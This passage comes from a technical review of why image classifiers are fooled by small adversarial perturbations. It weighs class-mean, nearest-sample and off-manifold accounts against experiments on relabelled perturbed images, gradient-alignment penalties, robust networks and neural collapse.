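Jetley and colleagues also restricted an attack to different sets of directions. The attack needed only a short perturbation when images reduced to the same directions were still recognisable to people. They took this to mean that attacks exploit real features of the classes. However, they built the larger sets by adding directions to the smaller ones. Each added direction reveals more of the image and gives the attacker more freedom, so recognisable images would coincide with short perturbations to some extent even if attacks did not exploit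 such features.

### Training on perturbed images with the wrong labels

Universal vectors and class directions show that perturbations share something, but not whether the shared part contains information about the target class. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and used PGD on an ordinary network to move the image toward that class. They limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. Each perturbed image kept its old appearance but was labeled with the target class, so a picture that people see as a cat might be labeled "bird". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on clean images with their true labels.

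They assigned the targets in two ways. The first was to draw them at random, so the visible object gave almost no information about the label. The second was to always use the next class in the list, so the visible object predicted the label perfectly during training but was misleading on the test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
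| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy, so the new networks learned a lot from perturbations that people can hardly see. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in its nine groups are dogs. Unless the researchers balanced the test images across groups, the accuracy depends heavily on the dog group.

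With random targets, a new network could learn partly from visible features of the target class, which PGD may slightly strengthen. The researcher Gabriel Goh estimated this effect, and Ilyas and colleagues report that it accounts for a small amount of test accuracy. When the target is always the next class, the far stronger visible features of the original object mislead the network, so the 43.7% result is more convincing.

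They also repeated the procedure with perturbations from an adversarially trained network. Perturbations of length 0.5 were usually too small to change that network's answers. When the target was always the next class, the new network scored only 5.8% on the true labels. It scored 65.5% when they also shifted the test labels by one class, so it had learned to label each object as the next class. The procedure alone therefore does not explain the success with ordinary perturbations.

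Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the test with a different network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.1% for random targets and 42.8% for the next class, compared with 92.9% and 38.4% on MNIST. They also added the perturbations to pure noise, to remove any contribution from the original images. Networks trained on this perturbed noise recognised 27.9% of MNIST digits and 30.2% of Fashion-MNIST items, but only 10.2% of CIFAR-10 images, which is no better than guessing.

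If the direction into a class were the same for every starting image, a network should learn about as much from perturbed noise as from perturbed photographs. The CIFAR-10 failure suggests that the direction depends on the starting image. Kumano and colleagues suggest that the failure may instead occur because noise and photographs differ too much for a network to apply what it learned from one to the other.

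The relabelling results are compatible with the nearest-sample account. Suppose $x$ and its nearest target-class image $z$ are 10 units apart. A perturbation of length 0.5 from $x$ toward $z$ gives $0.95x + 0.05z$, which is $x$ with a faint copy of $z$ on top. A network could learn to recognise the target class from thousands of such copies.

The class-mean account explains these results less well. It predicts the same blurred pattern for every image with a given source and target class, and a network that learned only these patterns would probably classify clean photographs about as accurately as a linear classifier. Linear classifiers on raw CIFAR-10 pixels usually reach around 40%, so accuracies of 63% and 77% suggest that the perturbations contain more than the difference between two class averages.

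### Do the perturbations contain class features?

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the results to non-robust features, patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Two networks trained on the same classes are likely to learn similar features, so perturbations that fool one should also fool the other. To check this, they trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The original perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. This fits their explanation, but five architectures are a small sample.

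The dimpled manifold model suggests another explanation. Each perturbed image lies just across the first network's boundary, on the side that matches its new label. A new network that fits these labels might have to reproduce much of that boundary, and would then classify clean images correctly. The perturbations would not need to resemble anything in the target class.

The chessboard picture shows a difficulty with this reading. Perturbed red points lie just below the sheet and are labeled "blue", while perturbed blue points lie just above it and are labeled "red". A flat boundary along the sheet separates the two groups, but the clean points lie on that boundary, so it gives them no class. An explanation of the test accuracy based on the dimpled manifold model therefore also needs a reason why the new network would form the old dimples again.

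Ilyas and colleagues report that in 2019 Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but, by design, do not transfer to others, and that networks trained on them did not become good classifiers. An adversarial perturbation therefore doesn't have to carry useful information about the target class. They accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one sufficient cause of vulnerability.

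The same result weakens the dimpled-manifold reading. Nakkiran's perturbed images also lie across the first network's boundary, and their labels match that network's predictions. If this match were enough to teach a new network, the new network should have learned from these images too, but it did not. A single image probably has adversarial directions of both kinds, since Paiton and colleagues found dozens of perpendicular ones per image. What sets a perturbation's direction may therefore depend on which of them the attack finds.

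*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to the way networks store features. This explanation is compatible with any of the data-based accounts, because the stored features must come from the training images.

Several networks can share a perturbation direction for one photograph without that direction working on any other. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* averaged the perturbations that several networks gave for an image, and in one example the shape of a frog emerged. The paper describes a generation effect, in which the perturbation adds features of another class, and a masking effect, which depends on what the particular image shows and so need not carry over to other images.

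### Perturbations as sums over the training set

For some simple networks, we can write the adversarial direction as a sum over the training images and see how much each one contributes. Kumano and colleagues did this for two-layer networks that train indefinitely on nearly perpendicular images, using the theory behind the cluster results of Frei, Vardi and colleagues. With labels $y_k = \pm 1$, the shortest perturbation of every image runs along

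$$\pm \sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k$$

The sign depends on the target class. The weights $\lambda_k$ do not depend on the attacked image, so all images of a class share one direction. If all the weights were equal and the classes had the same size, that direction would be the difference between the class means.

But the theorem only limits the weights to a certain range. If all images have the same length, the largest weight can be up to $3/\gamma^2$ times the smallest, where $\gamma$ is the slope of the activation function for negative inputs. This is a factor of 12 for $\gamma = 0.5$. The direction could then differ noticeably from the difference between the class means, even though it is the same for every image.

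In a second paper, the authors dropped the assumption of perpendicular images but required very wide networks. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the perturbation of an image $x$ is then parallel to

$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\Phi(x, x_k)\,x_k + \xi$$

for the simplest loss function. Here $T$ is the training time, $N$ is the number of training images, and $\xi$ is a remainder that matters less in higher dimensions and after longer training. The factor $\Phi(x, x_k)$ is larger for training images that are more similar to $x$, so nearby images do count for more.

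The formula also lets us calculate how much more nearby training images count. With the standard ReLU activation, $\Phi$ is the probability that a neuron with random initial weights is active for both images. If all images have length $\sqrt{d}$, this is 1/2 for two identical images, 1/3 for perpendicular ones and 1/4 for opposite ones. The closest possible training image therefore counts only 1.5 times as much as a perpendicular one. Among 5,000 target-class images, the ten nearest would together have at most 0.4% of the total weight.

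In this setting, the direction is close to the difference between the class means, with a slight tilt that depends on the attacked image. With other loss functions, each training image is also weighted by the slope of its loss, summed over training. Under the common logistic loss, images that the network misclassifies for a long time get more weight than images it learns quickly. The direction then depends on individual images, mainly the difficult ones rather than those closest to $x$.

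How far this applies to real networks is uncertain. The proof needs the number of neurons to grow with the square of the input dimension, which is more than 9 million for CIFAR-10. The authors found that about 100 neurons were enough to confirm their results on Gaussian data, so the requirement may be stricter than necessary. A more serious limitation is that the neurons hardly change during training in this theory. The authors acknowledge that their formula covers only the raw images, whereas deep networks learn higher-level features that attacks are thought to exploit.

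### Removing the nearest images

The wide-network formula also predicts that removing an image's nearest target-class samples and retraining can leave the perturbation's direction almost unchanged. For two classes of 5,000 images each, all of equal length and nearly perpendicular to one another, removing the ten nearest would give a new direction with a cosine of about 0.999 to the old one. If the images of a class have much in common, the change would usually be even smaller. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, the same removal would turn the perturbation toward a different image.

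Szegedy and colleagues' split of MNIST is an extreme version of this test because it replaces every training image at once. The perturbation's direction changed substantially but kept much of its old component. We can't tell from the split alone which replaced images caused the change. They could be images near the attacked digit, near the boundary or hard to learn.

Training three groups of networks, each with the same number of images deleted from the training set, could separate these possibilities. The first group would be trained without the nearest target-class images, the second without the images that most influence the attacked image's score, and the third without a random selection.

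The most influential training images can easily differ from the nearest ones. In the wide-network formula, a training image perpendicular to $x$ outweighs an exact copy of $x$ if its accumulated loss slope is more than 1.5 times the copy's. A deletion test that removed only the most influential images could therefore change the perturbation's direction a great deal without providing much evidence for the nearest-sample account.

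## Training a network's gradients to point at neighbours or class means

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks whose gradients had to point toward images of each class, then measured how well these networks withstood attacks. This method changes the gradients directly, whereas a deletion test changes them only through the training images.

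Ganz and colleagues studied perceptually aligned gradients. A network has these if following its gradient toward a class adds features that people associate with that class. Earlier work had found such gradients in networks that withstand attacks, and Ganz and colleagues asked whether giving a network such gradients makes it robust. Because they tried several targets for the gradients, their results also bear on the nearest-sample and class-mean accounts.

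### The penalty and its four targets

For each class $t$, the gradient $\nabla_x f_t(x)$ is the direction that raises the score $f_t$ fastest. Ganz and colleagues added a penalty to the usual classification loss, the cross-entropy:

$$L_{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{C} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\; g_t(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $g_t(x)$ is the intended direction for class $t$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. The penalty constrains the direction of each gradient but not its length. Training used only unperturbed images, so any robustness had to come from the gradients.

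For three of the targets, $g_t(x) = r_t - x$, the arrow from the image to a representative of class $t$:

- One image: $r_t$ is an arbitrary training image of the class, the same for every $x$.
- Class mean: $r_t$ is the average of all training images of the class, which can be scaled up to the length of a normal image.
- Nearest neighbour: $r_t$ is the image closest to $x$ in pixel space among a small random sample from the class.

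The fourth target comes from a diffusion model. Given a noisy image and a class, the model estimates the clean image. Ganz and colleagues took the difference between the model's outputs with and without the class. Up to scale, this is $D_t(x) - D(x)$, where $D_t(x)$ is the estimate for class $t$ and $D(x)$ is the estimate without a class.

The diffusion target is related to the nearest-neighbour and class-mean targets. If the diffusion model had simply memorised its training images $z_i$, its best estimate for class $t$ would be a weighted average of that class's images, with weights proportional to $\exp(-\|x - z_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. With little noise, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest image, and with a lot of noise, the average approaches the class mean. Ganz and colleagues found that very high noise gave directions unrelated to the image and very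 low noise gave meaningless ones, so they used an intermediate level. Real diffusion models do more than average their training images, which is presumably why this target showed recognisable parts of a horse on the object, while the other three showed a ghostly overlay of two subtracted pictures.

### Six clusters on a line

The toy problem has 6,000 points on a straight line in the plane, in six clusters that alternate between two classes. Neighbouring clusters are about 45 units apart. A small network with ordinary training classified every test point correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.0% under a PGD attack of length 15. When trained with the nearest-neighbour penalty, the network had 75.5% accuracy under the same attack.

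The ordinary network's boundary closely followed the line of points, as the dimpled manifold model predicts. The penalty moved the boundary away from the points, but not as far as halfway between the clusters. Boundaries at the halfway position would be about 22 units from the cluster centres and would withstand almost every attack of length 15.

We can't tell from the toy experiment whether neighbours are a better target than class means. All the points lie on a line, so the direction from one to another runs along that line, whether the target is the nearest neighbour, an arbitrary image or a class mean. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that removing the part of the gradient perpendicular to the line makes the network more robust.

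### Results on photographs

The main experiments used ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The first version of the paper tested it with 20 steps of PGD. The 2023 published version used AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks, and added the diffusion target. The Euclidean limit was 0.5, and the per-pixel limit was 8/255.

| Target | Clean accuracy | Per-pixel limit, PGD | Euclidean limit, PGD | Euclidean limit, AutoAttack |
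|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 93.61% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One image | 79.46% | 16.57% | 49.68% | 46.63% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 15.65% | 50.62% | 47.25% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 10.58% | 46.33% | 42.12% |
| Diffusion model | not in first version | not in first version | not in first version | 55.39% |

All four targets made the network far more robust, but the first three lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 14 points. Ganz and colleagues suggest that accuracy was lower under the per-pixel limit because the cosine is a Euclidean measure. The per-pixel attack is also larger, with a Euclidean length of up to about 1.7.

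The nearest neighbour did worse than an arbitrary image of the same class. If gradients naturally pointed at nearby target-class images, we would expect the nearest neighbour to do better. But the neighbour came from a small random sample of each class, so it was usually not the closest image in the training set. Searching the full training set would probably not change the result much, because distances concentrate in high dimensions.

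The gaps between the three are also hard to interpret because the table has no error bars and apparently reports one network per target. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone could produce the 0.6-point gap between the class mean and the single image. It is unlikely to produce the 4.5-point gap between the single image and the nearest neighbour, but differences between training runs might.

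Results on other data make the ranking look even less certain. On STL, a dataset of larger photographs in ten classes, the nearest neighbour did best of the three in the first version of the paper, rather than worst. Against perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 1.5, accuracy was 36.65% for one arbitrary image, 40.65% for the class mean and 41.94% for the nearest neighbour. On CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, the three targets gave nearly the same results. The nearest neighbour therefore has no consistent advantage over the class mean, and its advantage over an arbitrary image depends on the dataset.

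The diffusion target did better than the class mean on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack with a Euclidean limit was 2.37% with ordinary training, 19.21% with the class mean and 25.21% with the diffusion model. The training conditions were not quite equal, because the best penalty weight on CIFAR-10 was 1.5 for the diffusion target and 0.2 for the others, though a target that allows a heavier penalty may be closer to what a good classifier needs.

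### What the penalty does to the boundary

An attack from class $y$ to class $t$ depends on the difference between the two scores, so we need the difference between their gradients. If both gradients matched their arrows in length as well as direction, the image would cancel:

$$(r_t - x) - (r_y - x) = r_t - r_y$$

For the class-mean target, the shared direction is the difference between the two class means. The penalty starts with a different direction for each image but ends up imposing the class-mean account's single direction on all of them. For the one-image target, the shared direction runs from one arbitrary image to another.

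The $x$ terms cancel only approximately because the cosine ignores the gradients' lengths. If the gradients are $a_t(r_t - x)$ and $a_y(r_y - x)$, a multiple of $x$ remains whenever $a_t$ and $a_y$ differ. But if one of these factors is 1.5 times the other, and all the images are equally long and mutually perpendicular after we subtract the average image, the directions for two different images $x$ still have a cosine of 0.93. So the one-image target imposes a nearly global direction even when the factors differ moderately.

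For the nearest-neighbour target, the difference is $z_t - z_y$, where $z_t$ and $z_y$ are the images closest to $x$ in each class, so it varies from image to image. This direction is perpendicular to the boundary between the two images' cells in a nearest-neighbour classifier, so the penalty pushes the network to imitate that classifier. In the same way, the class-mean target pushes the network to imitate a nearest-centroid classifier.

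None of the networks came close to behaving like these simple classifiers. If a network's gradients perfectly matched the one-image or class-mean targets at every input, all its decision boundaries would be flat, and linear classifiers on raw CIFAR-10 pixels reach only around 40% accuracy. The trained networks reached about 80%, so the classification loss must have kept their gradients far from matching the targets perfectly.

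Training the gradients to point at neighbours did not put the boundary halfway to them. A halfway boundary on CIFAR-10 would be at least 28/255 from each image. An attack limited to 8/255 reduced the nearest-neighbour network's accuracy to 10.58%, fooling the network on about 87% of the images it had classified correctly.

We also learn little about how a network classifies from the gradient of a single class's score. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can change an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Adding the same function of $x$ to every class's score changes all the gradients by the same vector, but the differences between scores, and therefore the network's answers, stay the same.

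This matters here because all the arrows $r_t - x$ share the term $-x$. A network could add $-\frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$, multiplied by a large constant, to every score. Under the same assumptions about perpendicular images, each gradient would then have a cosine of about 0.71 with its one-image arrow, although no prediction had changed. The penalty can therefore fall a long way without affecting the boundary. (The diffusion target doesn't have this problem to the same degree, since subtracting the estimate without a class removes the shared part.)

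A shared term can't make a network robust, though, so the penalty must also have changed the differences between scores. This is reasonable evidence that ordinary networks don't already have gradients of this kind. If they did, the penalty would have had little to correct beyond the shared term, and accuracy under attack would have stayed near zero.

It is still indirect evidence about direction. To first order, the distance to the boundary is the gap between two scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients, and a penalty on direction can change both the gap and the length. Ganz and colleagues already had the tools to measure the direction in ordinary networks. Computing the cosine between $\nabla_x f_t - \nabla_x f_y$ and $r_t - r_y$, without training on it, would supply much of the missing evidence for all three representatives.

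### Targets with no other class in them

Training a network's gradients to match a target can make the network robust even if the target doesn't describe how ordinary networks work. The clearest example is *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), in which Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba trained gradients on ImageNet to match the edges of the input image. Their target, a map of how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, contains no image of another class and is the same whichever class's gradient they are training.

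They used a vision transformer and AutoAttack with a per-pixel limit of 4/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% |
| Gradients aligned with the image's edges | 76.80% | 35.02% |
| Penalty on the length of the gradient | 77.78% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.16% |

The success of the class-mean target is not good evidence that ordinary adversarial perturbations follow class means. The edge target achieved more than 60% of the robustness of adversarial training, even though the ordinary network's gradients tended to be strongest away from an image's edges (a correlation of -0.45). For the adversarially trained network, the correlation was 0.56.

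In the third row, penalising only the length of the gradient worked much better than aligning it with edges, which is some evidence against the view that direction is what matters. The length penalty also produced gradients that followed edges as closely as those of the adversarially trained network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the edge result as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. It seems at least as likely that both penalties discourage the network from relying on faint patterns, which would both make it robust and change how its gradients look.

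That would also explain why an arbitrary image works as a target. If a network has to use the coarse patterns in which photographs differ, a tiny change in the input can't easily cause a large change in its scores.

The method has also worked outside vision. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) applied a version of Ganz and colleagues' loss to a sentence classifier, using a language model's hidden activations in place of pixels. The variant with the full gradient-alignment loss was the most robust of those compared.

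### Why robust networks' perturbations resemble the target class

*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) compared very large targeted perturbations of ImageNet images for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The perturbations had a length of 40, or about 0.10 per pixel value if spread evenly. The perturbed image looked like a grainy version of the original photograph for the ordinary network, but took on visible features of the target class for the adversarially trained one.

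The same happened with randomized smoothing, which makes a network robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the input, without adversarial training. The attack tended to produce a single object of the target class when the noise was high, and parts of such objects scattered across the image when it was low. When Kaur and colleagues used the smoothed network to generate a solar dish, they got several overlapping dishes. These look like features that the network associates with the class, rather than a step toward any one training photograph.

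Small untargeted perturbations of robust networks can resemble the input image, as they did in the examples of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. This fits the masking effect, in which a perturbation weakens features already present in the image. The finding that robust networks' perturbations look like the target class therefore applies mainly to large, targeted perturbations.

One explanation is that robust training removes boundary tilting. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, passed adversarial examples through a generative model's encoder and decoder and measured how much they changed. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, examples made for robust networks changed less, which suggests they lay closer to the image manifold. Training against stronger attacks reduced the change further.

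Kim and colleagues conjecture that robust training straightens the decision boundary until perturbations point toward the other class. This held when they tested it on two Gaussian clouds in the plane, as the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues would predict. The evidence from photographs is weaker because their measure relies on a generative model. Such models usually reproduce coarse patterns better than fine ones, so any smooth perturbation would score well, whether or not it pointed toward the other class.

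*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) measured the gradient's direction more directly. In one comparison, the fraction of the gradient that lay along the manifold was 0.68 for a robust network and 0.31 for an ordinary one.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proved that a network's gradient lies along the manifold exactly when the network is insensitive to small random changes perpendicular to it. This is close to a restatement, since for very small changes a network's sensitivity in a direction is the gradient's component in that direction. Their argument for why training produces such networks is more informative. A penalty on the gradient applies equally to its on-manifold and off-manifold parts, but the network needs the on-manifold part to tell the classes apart and can shrink the off-manifold part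 without losing accuracy. They acknowledge they have no rigorous proof of this step.

They also considered the best possible classifier, one that knows the exact probability density $p(x \mid t)$ of every class. From their formula for its gradient, the direction from class $s$ to class $t$ is

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid t) - \nabla_x \log p(x \mid s)$$

This is probably the closest to a precise version of the global-difference account, because it compares the two class distributions at the point $x$. For two round Gaussian clouds of equal size, it reduces to the difference between the class means. If each class consists of many tight clusters, it depends mainly on the clusters near $x$, so neighbours matter. The accounts therefore differ in their assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

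Srinivas and colleagues also proved that this ideal gradient is zero in any part of the image that has nothing to do with the class, such as a background that is equally common for cats and dogs. The direction from an image to its neighbour always includes the difference in background. So even for an ideal classifier, a large part of the nearest-sample direction would not affect the output.

The test of the theory used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods and ten random seeds, and a 128-dimensional autoencoder to estimate the manifold. Weakly regularised networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Stronger regularisation first reduced only the off-manifold sensitivity. When it began to reduce the on-manifold sensitivity too, accuracy fell steeply. The networks' gradients looked most like those of a diffusion model at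 intermediate levels of regularisation.

The comparison with the diffusion model has the same weakness as the penalty of Ganz and colleagues. For the main CIFAR-10 result, Srinivas and colleagues added up the gradients of all ten scores. Adding the same function to every score changes this sum without changing any prediction, so we can't infer the adversarial direction from the sum. They got similar results from the gradient of the predicted class's score alone, but the added function changes that gradient too. The sensitivity measurements don't have this problem if they use the network's output probabilities, as the paper's definition of a network implies.

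*The Scissors Effect* (2026) confirms that robust and ordinary gradients behave differently. It measured how far a gradient turns when the input changes very slightly. The average cosine between the gradients before and after was 0.98 to 1.00 for robust networks, 0.85 for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 0.64 (a turn of about 50 degrees) for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The direction to a neighbour or a class mean hardly changes under such a small shift, so the ImageNet network's gradients could have an average cosine of at most about 0.9 with any such direction, and the true value is probably far lower.

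*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studied attacks that try to reconstruct a network's training data. The gradients of more robust networks generally had more recognisable structure, which may be why these networks also leaked more about their training data. This suggests that a robust network's gradients carry more visible information about the training data, but it doesn't show whether that information concerns single images or whole classes.

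People may also read too much into the resemblance. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers. Each of the four networks agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images generated for its pairs. The average had to be 50%, because every human answer matches exactly one network of the pair. The result therefore shows only that no network was clearly closer to people than the others.

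Reznik and colleagues' test of 17 other robust networks is more informative, because the images were not designed to fool those networks. The networks agreed with individual people on 67.3% of answers, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. Among the 17, they found no significant link between a network's accuracy under attack and its agreement with people.

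## Class means and neighbours in hidden layers

An ordinary network's perturbations look like noise in pixel space, but they may have a simple direction in the hidden layers. These layers turn an image into a list of features, and the network compares the classes only in its last layer. The class-mean and nearest-sample accounts could therefore hold in feature space even if they fail in pixel space.

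### From features back to pixels

Let the features $\phi(x)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer, and let the class vector $w_c$ be the output layer's weights for class $c$. The score of class $c$ is $w_c \cdot \phi(x)$ plus a constant, so the output layer is a linear classifier of the features. *The Odds are Odd* proves that if an attacker could change the features directly, the best change from class $y$ to class $t$ under a limit on Euclidean length would be along $w_t - w_y$ for every image.

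Attackers can change only the pixels, though. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of how fast each feature changes with each pixel value, with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. By the chain rule, the gradient of the difference between the two scores is

$$\nabla_x\big(f_t(x) - f_y(x)\big) = J(x)^\top (w_t - w_y)$$

The class part, $w_t - w_y$, is the same for every image, but the Jacobian varies because different images activate different neurons. A direction can therefore be shared by all images in feature space and still differ between them in pixel space.

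A small example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that images have two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that the second pixel is 0 in every natural image. Two source images, A and B, have first pixels of 0 and 1, and two target images have first pixels of 3 and 4. The network computes two features:

$$\phi_1 = x_1 + 5x_2\cos(\pi x_1), \qquad \phi_2 = x_2$$

For natural images the features are simply $(x_1, 0)$. The class vectors differ by $w_t - w_y = (1, 0)$, which is also the direction between the class means in feature space, and the boundary is at $\phi_1 = 2$. The Jacobians at the two source images are

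$$J_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gradients are therefore $(1, 5)$ for A and $(1, -5)$ for B. They are almost opposite, with a cosine of -0.92, and each has a cosine of only 0.2 with the direction to the target images. But a small step along each gradient moves the features in the directions $(26, 5)$ and $(26, -5)$, which both have a cosine of 0.98 with the line between the class means. Image A crosses the boundary after about 0.4 units, although the nearest target image is 3 units away.

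In this example, the class-mean account is right in feature space and the off-manifold account is right in pixel space, so the two are compatible. The example also meets the condition that Tramèr and colleagues set for class-mean shifts, because moving an image along the class means in pixel space also moves its features along the class means. The shift fools the network, but for image A it takes 2 units instead of 0.4. The example doesn't explain why a real network would respond so steeply to the second pixel. The formula divides the adversarial direction into a class part and a Jacobian, and a full explanation has to cover both.

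*The Odds are Odd* also measured how PGD perturbations move the features in a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. They moved the features much further than random noise of about the same length did, both overall and along $w_t - w_y$. As the perturbation grew, the features moved along $w_t - w_y$ at a nearly constant rate, so the linear formula seems to hold over the distances that matter.

The alignment itself is weaker evidence. The paper measured it as a dot product, which grows with the size of the feature change even if the angle stays the same. Any perturbation that moves an image from class $y$ to class $t$ also has to raise the score of $t$ relative to $y$, which guarantees some movement along $w_t - w_y$. A cosine would have shown how much of the movement was in other directions.

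### Class vectors and class averages

The class-mean account holds in feature space only if $w_t - w_y$ matches the difference between the classes' average features. A theorem in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* (Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu, 2020) seems to settle this. It states that a network with a linear last layer always predicts the class whose "centroid" is nearest in the last hidden layer, provided that the layer's dimension is at least the number of classes minus one.

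But each of these centroids is a class vector plus a shift $v$, not an average of a few images or of a whole class. The shift is the same for all classes, so it cancels when their scores are compared, and it is chosen to give all the centroids the same length. The theorem applies equally to an untrained network with random weights, so it can't show how the adversarial direction relates to the training images. Some centroids may even have negative coordinates, which no image's features can have, since ReLU activations are never negative.

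Training can create the missing connection through neural collapse, a pattern that Vardan Papyan and two colleagues described in 2020. It appears when training continues long after the network has stopped making errors on its training images. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, describe four parts of it in the last hidden layer:

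- The features of every training image approach the mean features of its class.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. With $C$ classes, any two have a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$, which for ten classes is an angle of 96 degrees.
- Each class vector points in the same direction as its class mean.
- The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest mean.

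With full collapse, $w_t - w_y$ is parallel to the difference between the class means in feature space, so the class-mean account is exactly right in that space. The nearest-sample account is also right, because all training images of the target class have the same features, and so do all training images of the source class. The vectors to the nearest sample, to a local average and to the class mean are therefore identical, so we can't use the last hidden layer of a collapsed network to decide which account is better.

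Su and colleagues confirmed that test images' features don't fully collapse to their class means, so test images could show whether attacks move features toward the nearest target-class images or toward the class mean. We would need the cosines between the change in an attacked test image's features and the directions to its feature-space neighbours and to the class mean, which Su and colleagues did not report.

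### Collapsed features under attack

Su and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 until their features collapsed, then attacked the training images with PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. Random noise of the same size hardly disturbed the collapse, but after the attack, the average features of the perturbed images in each true class no longer formed any regular pattern.

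The pattern partly returned when they grouped the images by the wrong class the network now assigned. Each group's average features pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that wrong class, deviating little compared with the 96 degrees between classes. They call this "cluster leaping", and it also happened when they chose the target themselves, moving every image to the next class in the list. However, the lengths of the averages varied from class to class, and the features of single images scattered around them.

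This is probably the best evidence for a class-mean account in any space, but it applies to averages over many perturbed images. Averaging cancels whatever is specific to each image, so the average can have a small angle even if individual images have large ones. The attack's perturbation budget was also far larger than it needed to cross the boundary. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, and for a targeted attack that means pushing the features further toward the target's class vector, which collapse has already aligned with the target's class mean. The shortest perturbation would stop at the boundary, roughly halfway between the two means, and might move the features in a different direction to reach it.

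Collapse makes the shortness of perturbations more puzzling, since the features of different classes are now as far apart as they can be for their size. Hess and colleagues proved a lower limit on the length of any perturbation that changes the label from class $k$ to class $l$:

$$\frac{\|Z_l - Z_k\| - \|\phi(x') - Z_l\| - \|\phi(x) - Z_k\|}{L}$$

Here $Z_k$ and $Z_l$ are the two centroids, $x'$ is the perturbed image, and $L$ is the largest factor by which the hidden layers can stretch a distance. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it also works for class means. A short perturbation can move the features from near one class mean to near another only if $L$ is large, which means that the hidden layers stretch some pixel directions greatly, as in the two-pixel example.

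Collapse is neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. Ordinary networks collapse but are still easy to fool. Adversarially trained networks also collapse, and their clean and perturbed images share the same class means. But networks trained with TRADES, another robust training method, did not collapse in Su and colleagues' tests, even though their training loss approached zero.

They also tested a classifier that picked the nearest class mean in an early layer of an ordinary network. It labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, while the network itself got none right, and they describe the early layers as surprisingly robust. However, they found that clean and attacked images were indistinguishable there, so the early-layer classifier was probably about 40% accurate on clean images too, which is about what a linear classifier achieves on raw CIFAR-10 pixels. The attack was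 also designed to fool the full network, and an attack on the early-layer classifier itself might well have succeeded more often.

An adversarial perturbation hardly moves early features toward the target class, and it starts to resemble that class only after later layers have amplified it.

### Neighbours layer by layer

For each layer of a network, Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, identified the 75 training images whose activations were most similar to those of an attacked image. These neighbours mostly belonged to the image's true class in the early layers, but gradually shifted to the wrong class in later layers.

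They turned this into a classifier that bases its answer on the neighbours from all layers, and tested it on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Its accuracy was 94%, 81% and 75% respectively against an attack that looks for the shortest perturbation, but 14% to 18% against an iterative attack similar to PGD, which uses its whole size limit. The plain networks were below 7% accurate in every case. A perturbation that only just crosses the boundary therefore seems to leave the image among neighbours of its true class in many layers.

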